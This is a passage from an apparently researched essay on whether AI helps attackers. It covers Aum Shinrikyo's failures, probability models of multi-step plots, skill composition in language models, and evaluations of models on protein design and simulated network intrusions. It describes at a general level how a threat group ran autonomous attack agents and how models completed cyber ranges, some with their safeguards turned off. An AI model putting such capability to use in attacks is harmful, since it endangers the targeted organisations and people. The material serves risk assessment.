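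Both sides are partly right. A kit does replace skill on the standard task it was designed for, but skill is needed again when the kit doesn't work and someone has to find out why. Some tacit knowledge, such as how to keep a steady hand, is hard to put into words. The rest has just not been written down, such as why a particular step tends to fail, and an experienced colleague could explain it to anyone who asked.

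Unlike a paper, a model can answer follow-up questions, so AI may weaken the part of the barrier that comes from knowledge that simply hasn't been written down well before it affects the rest. Only laboratory trials can measure how much this helps a beginner doing lab work.

### Helpers who refuse, err or inform

A plotter who lacks a skill has reason to recruit someone who has it, and each additional person puts the plot at risk. In March 1995, shortly before the sarin attack, Aum planned to spray a toxin in a Tokyo subway station. Olson reports that the member who was supposed to fill the sprayers chose not to. The toxin may well have been harmless, like the cult's earlier batches, but the member's decision stopped the attack either way.

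Helpers also make mistakes. Both of Aum's programmes had repeated accidents, though these did not persuade the leaders to stop. Helpers can also expose a plot, deliberately or by talking carelessly. The cult seems to have understood this danger. In 1989, members killed a fellow member who had become disillusioned after a friend died in the cult's care and had tried to leave.

Each person a group recruits adds skills but might also inform on it, so a group small enough to keep its secret may not be able to do the work. Aum chose a small circle and had less expertise as a result. Danzig's team expects other groups that want such weapons to face the same choice between secrecy and skill.

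An organisation can make its members less likely to refuse to help with deliberate harm. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out the crimes themselves, while many of those who staffed its weapons facilities probably did not know what the facilities were for, and so had no reason to refuse. Members who had already committed crimes found it hard to leave. Danzig's team found no evident resistance when the leaders moved from ordinary weapons to chemicals and pathogens, partly because the leaders persuaded, isolated or killed dissenters.

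Informing the authorities works only if someone acts on the information. When Aum sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. According to a newspaper column quoted by Wittes, the police also had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but could not prosecute because no Japanese law banned the manufacture of poison gas.

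AI could free a plotter from the dilemma by supplying skills without adding people. Amodei describes an obedient AI population as "a country of mercenaries" that terrorists might use. The comparison is apt up to a point, but human mercenaries can still talk to the police. Commercial models also refuse some requests, as the operator of the twelve hacking agents found, and their providers can monitor users. Companies add these safeguards deliberately, whereas a human accomplice may be reluctant out of fear or horror without any company's involvement. The same reluctance restrains governments when soldiers and officials refuse orders.

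### What earlier technologies supplied

Every technology that criminals have used supplied some of what they needed and left them to find the rest.

| Technology | What it supplied | What the user still had to bring |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | A lot of destructive force in a small device | Skill to build it safely, a way to deliver it, and the same effort again for each attack |
| Computers | Fast and exact execution of any program | The program, or someone who could write it |
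| The internet | Written information, and contact with distant victims and accomplices | Practical skill, and the judgement to tell good information from bad |
| Criminal markets | Ready-made tools, stolen access and hired specialists | Money, contacts, a choice of target, and the work of fitting the purchases together |

Explosives are easier to use than chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to a rule of thumb from Danzig's team, quoted by Fox News, makers of conventional bombs need days, chemists weeks, biologists months and nuclear terrorists years. This helps to explain why armed groups rely so heavily on bombs and guns. Kaczynski's campaign was limited because a bomb-maker who finishes one device has to start again on the next.

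The internet helped computer criminals more than it helped would-be weapon-makers. Weapon-makers could read instructions online, but this did little to give them the tacit knowledge they also needed. Computer criminals could download finished programs, which run as well for a beginner as for the expert who wrote them. In February 2000, a 15-year-old Canadian knocked Yahoo, CNN and other large websites offline, largely with tools that other people had written.

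Criminal markets let a buyer with enough money put together most of an operation without being able to program. Ransomware developers rent their software to partners for a share of the ransom, brokers sell access to networks they have already broken into, and other sellers hire out infected machines or launder the proceeds.

There is a serious objection to the claim that AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies. Computers and the internet were general-purpose technologies too, and people with no specialist skills could already buy the bundled skills of many specialists on existing markets. On this view, AI is just another source of those skills.

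The objection conflates two kinds of generality. A computer can run any program, but the user must first have the program. A bought tool contains an expert's skill as of the time it was finished, and it works in the situations the expert had in mind. If the victim's network is unusual, the buyer needs someone who understands both the tool and the network. Hiring that person brings back the problem of helpers, since a stranger on a criminal forum may cheat the buyer or be a police officer. A model that could write a program for the case at hand, detect that it had failed and rewrite it would supply something that neither the computer nor the market did.

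The Conti gang could buy from these markets, yet it kept 87 people on salary. This suggests that combining the purchased parts into a working business took a lot of labour, although Conti may have found employees cheaper than contractors.

The objection is much stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for rarer and more destructive projects. Thousands of criminals want ransomware, so specialists can make money serving them, and AI may mostly make that help cheaper and faster to get. Hardly anyone is trying to buy help with a biological weapon, and anyone who offered it would take a great risk for very few customers. AI therefore has the most to add where no market exists, but tacit knowledge is also the greatest obstacle there, which complicates the argument.

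### The arithmetic of many steps

A simple formula shows why a project with many steps is fragile. Suppose it needs *n* steps, all of which have to succeed, and suppose the result of one has no influence on the others. If the chance of success at the first step is *p*<sub>1</sub>, at the second *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

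In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer built his "O-ring theory" of economic development on a product of this kind. He named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, even though nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. In Kremer's theory, a firm's output depends on every worker doing their task well, so one careless worker can ruin everyone else's work. Good workers are therefore most valuable alongside other good workers, and Kremer uses this to explain why skilled people tend to end up in the same firms.

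The next table uses invented numbers to describe a project with eight steps. They are not evidence of how hard any real attack is.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|
| All eight at 50% | 0.4% |
| Seven at 50%, one raised to 90% | 0.7% |
| All eight at 80% | 17% |
| Seven at 90%, one stuck at 10% | 4.8% |
| All eight at 50%, with three tries at each | 34% |

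A brilliant specialist in one subject hardly helps a group that is mediocre at everything else. If a project has eight steps that must all succeed, and the group has a 50% chance at each, raising one step to 90% increases the project's chance of success from 0.4% to only 0.7%, so it still fails more than 99 times in 100. Moderate help with all eight steps does far more, even though no single step becomes as reliable as the one the specialist improved. This supports the concern about general-purpose AI, because a system that is fairly good at everything improves the odds at every step.

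The same specialist is worth much more to a strong group. If each of the other seven steps already has a 90% chance of success, raising the last from 50% to 90% raises the whole project's chance from 24% to 43%. Both groups multiply their chances by 1.8, but the strong group gains 19 percentage points while the mediocre group gains 0.3. Kremer's point about good workers therefore also applies to narrow tools, which add the most successful attacks when they reach people who are already competent.

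One step that stays difficult can cancel most of the progress on the others. If seven steps each have a 90% chance of success and one has a 10% chance, the project succeeds less than 5% of the time. Even if the other seven were certain to succeed, the project's chance would be only 10%, because it can't exceed the chance of the least likely step. The step that most limits the chance of success is the bottleneck step. Averaging the eight chances would not identify it. The average here is 80%, the same as for a project with eight steps at 80% each, which succeeds 17% of the time.

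Repeated tries change the result dramatically. If a step works half the time and a group can attempt it three times, it fails only when all three attempts fail:

$$1 - (1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.875$$

If a plan has eight independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has a 0.4% chance of succeeding. Allowing three attempts at each step raises the chance per step to 87.5% and the overall chance to 34%, without any improvement in skill. Danzig compared groups like Aum to players of Russian roulette, who may hear several clicks before the loaded chamber comes up.

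Each new attempt takes time and gives someone another chance to notice, so it matters how far a failure sets an attacker back. A hacker whose program fails can often try a new version within minutes, but Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at a biological attack stretched from 1990 to 1995, with a long break after the arrests of 1990.

Helpers fit into the calculation as a further set of terms. Suppose a plot needs five of them, and each independently has a 10% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is

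$$(1 - 0.1)^5 \approx 0.59$$

so the plot stays secret 59% of the time. If all eight steps are at 50%, the chance of overall success falls from 0.4% to about 0.2%. Replace the five people with a system that never informs on anyone, and at the same time raises all eight steps to 80%, and the chance goes from about 0.2% to 17%, an increase of more than seventyfold. Most of that comes from the skills. Getting rid of the helpers contributes a factor of only 1.7.

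The 10% figure would be far too high for some groups. If each of Conti's 87 salaried members had had a one-in-ten chance of exposing the gang to someone who could stop it, its chance of surviving would have been about 1 in 10,000. The gang's chat logs did eventually leak, but by then it had long been running as a business. Helpers restrain a plot more when they dislike its purpose more and when the police are more likely to act on a tip.

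### Where the formula misleads

In practice, success at one step is correlated with success at the others. A well-run group tends to be good at most steps, while a badly run one, like Aum's biological team, gets many of them wrong for the same reasons.

This can make a large difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all groups have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 50%, so applying the formula to the averages gives 0.4%. But the competent groups succeed 43% of the time and the others almost never do, so about 22% of all attempts succeed. An estimate based on a typical group would miss most of the danger, because nearly all the successes come from the competent half.

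The formula assumes a fixed list of steps, but attackers can also change the plan to avoid a step they find too hard. Aum relied on chemical weapons after its biological ones failed. Most armed groups never attempt either. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that bioterrorism accounts for about 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. If each step has a 50% chance of success, a three-step plan succeeds 12.5% of the time, roughly thirty times as often as an eight-step plan, and a group that only wants to frighten people has little reason to choose the longer one.

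The availability of an easier route affects how much AI assistance adds to the danger. If a model doubles the chance of success on a difficult route but still nobody takes it, the danger stays the same. If the model makes the difficult route more attractive than the easy one, both the number of attempts and the success rate rise. Groups that want to kill as many people as possible are the most likely to switch, since for them a bomb is a poor substitute for a weapon that could kill more.

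Finally, the formula counts anything short of complete success as a failure. In 1984 another cult, the Rajneeshees in Oregon, contaminated food with salmonella, infecting 751 people and putting 45 in hospital. Nobody died, so the attack failed by the standard of a mass-casualty weapon, but the cult only meant to make people ill for a short time.

Aum did want mass deaths, and it attacked Tokyo even though its main plant was out of service and it had no precise way to spread the poison. The attack still killed 14 people and injured thousands, though it did not bring down the government as Asahara had hoped it would.

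## How one model holds and combines many skills

A criminal group that needs a programmer, a chemist and a persuasive writer usually has to find three people. In one training run, a general-purpose model learns part of what each of them knows, as a by-product of learning to predict text.

### Why broad training gives broad skill

Developers start with a vast collection of text that includes textbooks, news, computer code and arguments on forums. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next (strictly, to every token). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the word that really came next gets a slightly higher probability, and it repeats this across the whole collection. Its measure of error is the cross-entropy loss,

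$$\ell = -\sum_i \log P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1 w_2 \dots w_i)$$

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. A word that the model rated almost certain adds very little to the total, and a word that it rated very unlikely adds a lot.

A model acquires skills without being given a list of them, because good predictions depend on them. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammar allows "they" to mean either group, so a reader needs to know something about councils and demonstrations to tell which is meant. A model that cannot tell who was afraid will make worse guesses about the rest of the article. Similarly, a model that cannot follow a proof or a program will make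 worse guesses about its next line. Because the model uses the same parameters for all text, a skill such as following cause and effect that reduces errors in one field is also available in others.

Larger models trained on more text make fewer errors, in a fairly regular way. For one family of models, researchers fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

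where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. The 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the model's own shortcomings. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Multiplying both by ten lowers it to 1.73. That is a fall of only 7%, but the part due to the model's shortcomings halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Arora and Goyal think this explains why a tiny change in the loss can go with a large change in what a model can do.

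### Why it is hard to leave out one field

Arora and Goyal treat training data as clusters of text, such as maths, newspapers, science and coding, that all draw on the same set of skills. If this is roughly right, a developer who leaves out the texts of one harmful field removes little of the skill behind it, because the model learns most of that skill from other texts. For example, a model that can explain how a vaccine works has learned a good deal about infection, and a model that can repair a security flaw can also recognise one.

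Some knowledge appears in only a few documents, and leaving those out of the training data should barely affect the model's abilities in other fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can stop a model from learning harmful capabilities while preserving harmless ones. The institute considers it unclear how precise or effective this is in practice. The method is most attractive for open-weight models, the subject of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), because users can easily remove most other safeguards.

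Filtering training data has two weaknesses that follow from the model's general skill. An agent with a web browser can look up a fact that was left out of its training. The danger may also come from combining pieces of information that are each harmless and useful, so no single document is an obvious one to remove.

### How scale could produce combinations

Skill composition means using several skills together on one task. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If there are 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose four is

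$$\binom{1000}{4} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 41 \text{ billion}$$

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) estimate that one large public training collection holds at most 50 billion sentences. Even if every sentence showed a different set of four skills, the collection would barely cover each set once, and real text often repeats the common sets. There are about 8 trillion sets of five skills, or 165 for every sentence. Newer collections are larger, but going from five skills to six multiplies the number of sets by about 166. A model that handles a fair share of these sets must therefore be combining skills itself, since it can't have seen most of the sets in training.

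Arora and Goyal offer a theory of how this happens. They assume that every piece of text requires a small, random set of skills, that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood the text, and that mistakes on those questions rise and fall with the model's avoidable error. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill.

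Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts. Scaling it up tenfold halves its avoidable error, so the larger model makes mistakes on about 5%. If the texts are joined in pairs, a pair contains a mistake at most 10% of the time, so the larger model does at least as well on pairs of texts as the smaller one did on single texts. Each joined text also needs twice as many skills, which can be grouped into pairs. By the same mathematics, the larger model is at least as competent at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends this result to sets of four skills.

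The theory takes the formula for the loss as given and cannot predict how fast ability grows within a specialised cluster. It also measures comprehension of texts like those in training, which is quite different from doing a job. Since models master frequent skills sooner than rare ones, they may well be late to acquire the unusual knowledge that an unusual crime requires.

The same two researchers and four colleagues built Skill-Mix to test how well models combine skills. The tester picks a random topic and a random set of skills from a list of 101, each with an entry or listing in Wikipedia, and the model must write a few sentences on the topic that use all the skills. One task was to write about duelling using a metaphor, everyday physics, a self-serving bias and a type of statistical argument. When Yu and colleagues took the test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes for each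 answer with four skills.

GPT-4, the strongest model Yu and colleagues tested, got full marks on 94% of pairs of skills, 52% of sets of four and 29% of sets of six, counting the best of three attempts. GPT-3.5 got full marks on 8% of sets of four, and the largest version of Llama 2 on none. In a stricter version of the test, which left out common skills and took off points for naming a skill instead of using it, GPT-4 succeeded with 12% of sets of five and 8% of sets of six. They estimate that the training text could have contained at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones, so more than a third of the successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, were new combinations. The estimate assumes that skills appear in text independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs.

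Writing two clever sentences about duelling is easier than carrying out a working operation, where each skill depends on correct output from the one before. Later research has focused on such chains of skills.

### Learning new combinations by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model anything new or only makes it use its existing strategies more often.

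Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning can teach models new combinations of skills. They first taught models single operations on strings of characters, *f* and *g*, but withheld *f(g(x))*, where the output of one operation becomes the input of the other. Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination, and the ability carried over to new settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports similar results in coding. A small model wrote simulations that combined features it had seen only separately, such as a moving box and gravity, and fully passed 60–70% of these tasks, up from almost none.

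Combining skills has proved harder in mathematics. Models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on each of two skills but still mostly failed at problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests this is because two parts of a simulation can often fit together as they are, whereas a hard maths problem may need a new line of reasoning. Its model stayed near zero on tasks that required a different kind of solution.

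Whether a model can combine its skills seems to depend largely on whether it has practised combining them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained one copy of a small model on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and another on sequences of insertions and deletions. The first copy improved at single operations but hardly at sequences, while the second improved at both. An early mistake in a sequence spoils every later step, and practice on single steps does not prepare a model for this. The gap was widest on tasks that branch and then merge, where the first copy's score fell to almost zero on longer problems, although it remained nearly perfect on each separate step.

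Reinforcement learning can extend what a model learns from examples that combine skills, but it works poorly without such examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the separate skills but had seen no combined examples did not improve. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on four-step chains below 3%. Training on combined examples raised it to 40–48%, and subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 50–61%.

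*Select and Improve* acknowledges that these failures are hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' success. The results may differ partly because of how well the models had learned the separate skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small model that learned these skills first and was then trained with reinforcement learning solved 37% of unfamiliar cases, compared with 10% for one trained only on combined examples.

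Scaffolding can do some of the combining that a model was not trained to do. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested small models that had been given separate skills as add-on blocks of parameters. Average accuracy was at most 7.6% when a model had to apply two skills in one go, but accuracy rose to between 88% and 100% when it applied them in two successive calls. The experiments supplied the right skills in the right order, though. Someone running a real project has to work those out, which may be the harder part. In *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reinforcement learning made models more reliable on maths problems they could already solve, but weak planning still blocked them on unfamiliar ones.

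Nearly all of these experiments used models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models may combine skills better. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58% to 78%. The small-model results are better evidence of what makes combining skills difficult than of what the leading models can't do.

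### Breadth in recent tests

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems in several fields, and its results are more useful here than a developer's claims about its own product. The next table gives the best results for models released up to October 2025.

| Field | Task | Human comparison | Best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | More than 280 open-ended questions | PhD-level experts scored 38% | About 60% above the experts' score |
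| Chemistry | More than 280 open-ended questions | PhD-level experts scored 48% | Above the experts, by a smaller margin |
| Cybersecurity | Apprentice-level tasks | Someone with under a year's experience | 50% success, up from under 9% in late 2023 |
| Software | Tasks that take a person at least an hour | Experts estimated the time needed | Over 40% success, up from under 5% in late 2023 |

AISI also found the first model that could complete any cyber tasks at the level of someone with ten years' experience. The best model may differ from row to row, so the table does not prove that one system has all these skills. Kan and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence, because they tested the same models on tasks from eleven fields.

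If people with doctorates get only 38% on a biology test, that is probably partly because the questions cover more of biology than any one of them has studied. The model's lead is therefore good evidence of breadth, but weaker evidence that it would beat each expert on the subject of their own doctorate.

These results are already old for such a fast-moving field. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

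### A general model that operates specialist tools

Some AI systems are far better than any chatbot at one job. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins, and other programs propose new proteins with a desired shape. The user has to decide which protein is worth changing, prepare the input and make sense of the output, which has required training in biology and programming. If a general model can do that work, many more people can use the specialist tool without any change to the tool itself.

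In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) at SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, tested how far AI models can combine skills. They divided a computer-based project to alter a viral protein into eight steps, and kept the virus and the intended change secret. Eleven researchers with relevant expertise attempted two of the steps and a separate planning task without AI help.

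The best models wrote more complete plans than the experts, scoring 0.88 or more out of 1 against the experts' 0.55, though the experts had only an hour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro were also better at picking the most promising designs, scoring 0.90 and 0.92 against the experts' 0.70. Claude matched the experts' average of 0.86 at running the design tool, and Gemini scored 0.76. Experts who had used such tools before scored 0.94, higher than either model.

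Seven of the fifteen models, including several newer than Claude Sonnet 4, refused every task, so the results do not show what the strongest models of the time could have done. Cai and colleagues had also installed the tools in advance, so the models did not have to do that fiddly job. The researchers did not test any designs in a laboratory.

A general model may also need specially built software before it can use a tool well. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi et al., 2026) describes connecting a general model to Rosetta, a leading protein-design program. The combination matched specialised models and human experts on proteins made of ordinary building blocks. It did comparably well with unusual building blocks, which the specialised models cannot handle. Instructions alone were often not enough for the model to produce valid commands, and good results depended on a structured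 environment around it. An expert has to build that environment, but many non-experts could then use copies of it.

### Uneven ability and the hardest step

The steps in Cai and colleagues' test show why a model that is good at most of a project may still fail to complete it. The table gives the share of ten attempts that earned a perfect score.

| Step | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
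| Find the protein's structure | 100% | 100% |
| Prepare the file | 100% | 100% |
| Identify what must stay unchanged | 30% | 0% |
| Choose a design strategy | 30% | 20% |
| Choose a design tool | 100% | 100% |
| Produce new designs | 50% | 40% |
| Choose a tool to check them | 100% | 100% |
| Pick the best designs | 60% | 90% |

Gemini's success rates average 71%, but if a project requires every step to succeed, multiplying those rates gives it a less than 3% chance of completing the project. Claude's chance is zero because it scored zero on one step, even though it scored 90% or more on five of the others.

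The true figures could be higher, because many imperfect answers earned partial credit and some might have been good enough to continue with. They could also be lower, because each step came with the correct results of the earlier ones, so mistakes never carried over. Three attempts at each step would raise Gemini's chance to about 35%, if the attempts were independent and the user could tell which had worked. A computer can often check whether a program runs, but recognising a good design strategy takes much of the knowledge needed to devise one.

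AISI found a similar gap in tests on plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. Given general instructions, models could find the necessary sequences online, but they struggled to complete a whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems also have trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks, and both weaknesses matter more in a real project than in an exam.

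High scores can also mislead when a developer trains a model to do well on a popular test. Yu and colleagues found that several models ranked above Llama 2 on a public leaderboard but were worse at combining skills. In Cai and colleagues' test, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored highest of any model at identifying what must stay unchanged, but scored zero at running the design tool. It apparently did the identification from memory, since it barely used its tools.

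A weakness in the model stops a project only if the user cannot make up for it. Gemini's two weakest steps required judgement about proteins, so an experienced protein engineer might do those steps unaided and leave the rest to the model. A beginner would have to rely on the model's answer, and might not discover it was wrong until the design failed in a laboratory.

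## How agents join the steps of a cyberattack

The fourth premise, that agents can join separate skills into an operation, is easiest to see in cyberattacks. An attacker on a computer network learns quickly whether a step has worked. A wrong password produces an error message within a second, whereas a mistake in a protein design may stay hidden until someone makes the protein. Attackers also usually leave traces that investigators can study afterwards.

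### The stages of an intrusion

Each stage of a break-in depends on something an earlier stage produced. The table divides a break-in into seven broad stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 14 goals (called tactics) and hundreds of techniques for reaching them.

| Stage | Who used to do it | What the next stage needs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: learning what systems and staff the target has | A researcher in public sources | A list of possible ways in |
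| Preparing tools | A programmer and a tester | Software that works on those systems |
| Initial access | An intruder, or someone good at deceiving staff | Control of one machine or account |
| Gaining privileges | An expert in operating systems and passwords | An administrator's powers |
| Lateral movement: going from machine to machine | A network specialist | Access to the machines that hold the valuable data |
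| Collection and removal of data | An analyst and a server administrator | A copy outside the victim's network |
| Making use of it | A negotiator, a money launderer or an intelligence officer | |

In a small gang, one person might do several of these jobs, while Conti had whole departments for some of them. Either way, someone had to pass the items in the last column from one job to the next, and that could go wrong in many ways. For example, if an intruder goes off shift without mentioning which account still works, the next person may lose hours working it out.

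### How an agent passes on a result

An agent needs no such handover, because a single running record holds the results of every stage. Let *g* be the goal that a person sets, and *h*<sub>t</sub> the record of everything the agent has done and received after *t* actions. The model *M* picks the next action *a*<sub>t</sub>, the scaffolding carries it out, and the result *r*<sub>t</sub> goes into the record:

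$$a_t = M(g, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t + (a_t, r_t)$$

If the agent comes across an administrator's password while looking for something else, the password is in the record the model uses to choose its next action. If a route fails, the model can return to reconnaissance and use whatever the failure revealed. A human team can do this too, but somebody has to tell the person doing the reconnaissance what happened.

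A long intrusion produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffolding saves notes and gives them back to the model later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that worked this way, labelled GTG-10007 (GTG stands for "generative threat group"). The group's software kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume in the middle of a campaign. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel. The group targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two of its operators as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company.

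Agents can also build on one another's work without sharing a record. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American think tank RAND, reports that one model used progress a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money.

But the record keeps the model's mistakes as well as its discoveries. If the model wrongly concludes that a password works, its later actions may depend on that error. The security-testing company Irregular says in *CyScenarioBench* that models commonly do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or fix their own errors. Testing each skill separately would miss these failures, so evaluators have built whole networks for models to attack.

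### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) best-known simulated network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and works without human help until it finishes or uses up 100 million tokens.

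AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the first complete attack by a model. AISI later tested other models, including Kimi K3, which it assessed jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table gives the results, with a dash where AISI's text has no figure.

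| Model | Average steps reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models by August 2026 (unnamed) | 28.5 | Up to 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between 3 and 6 successes could be luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists only 2 successes for GPT-5.5, the figure from AISI's earlier report. The trend over several models is much stronger evidence than any one row.

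Mythos Preview's main advantage over Opus 4.6, which is not visible in the averages, was that it sometimes got past the point where both models tended to stop and then completed the attack. Its ten attempts came to about 220 steps in total, of which its three complete attacks account for 96. The seven failures therefore reached step 18 on average, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did. Similarly, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

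AISI can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters because a skilled user could help a model past one difficult step, but would have to supervise the whole attack if the model loses track of the plan.

To complete a whole attack, an agent must be very reliable at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that got through each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of attacks, and one that got through each step 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. The steps are not equally hard or independent, but the calculation helps explain why results on whole attacks can rise sharply while scores on short tasks barely change.

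A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. An attacker who can afford twenty runs may need only one to succeed. In this simulation, the only loss from a failed run is the money spent on tokens.

The simulation is also easier than a real attack in other ways. It has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack starts inside the network, so it skips one of the stages at which real intrusions fail. The designers also deliberately included a route to the end. AISI and CAISI tested the closed American models with their safeguards switched off. AISI concludes that success shows an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has provided a way in.

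Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A few weeks later, AISI reported that the later version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

### A network with no planted route

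By the end of 2026, the hardest test was no longer open to the main objection to The Last Ones, that its designers had left a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberate route to the goal. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is hard to attribute to luck, since a model that failed a quarter of the time would have only about a 1 in 30 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs.

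The simulated company does sensitive commercial research and keeps its corporate, management and research systems in separate domains. The models' only instruction was to take control of the research domain. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor.

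AISI lists many caveats about its results. Each machine ran automatic protective software, but no person or AI was watching for an intrusion. AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into, though they had no login credentials.

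Results from Irregular suggest that the lack of defenders matters a great deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on short, separate challenges. Astra scored 100% on attacking simulated networks, against 94% for the older model, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. On evading detection, the skill that Zero Energy tested least, Astra scored 52%, against 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

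The same figures suggest that a model's performance on separate tasks does not reliably predict whether it can complete a whole operation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 6 to 15 points below its successor on short attack tasks, yet it failed on the Zero Energy network every time, while its successor always succeeded. The successor was probably better both at joining the steps and at inventing new techniques, which the network also required.

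In mid-2026, *AgentCyberRange* reported similar weaknesses in tests on another set of simulated networks. Leading systems could complete a fair share of realistic attack tasks, including some that required moving deeper into a network. But they missed hidden ways in, gave different results from one run to the next, and fell for decoy machines that exist only to reveal intruders.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence body, warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a competent security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. These views can both be true because, as he remarked in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,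 the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

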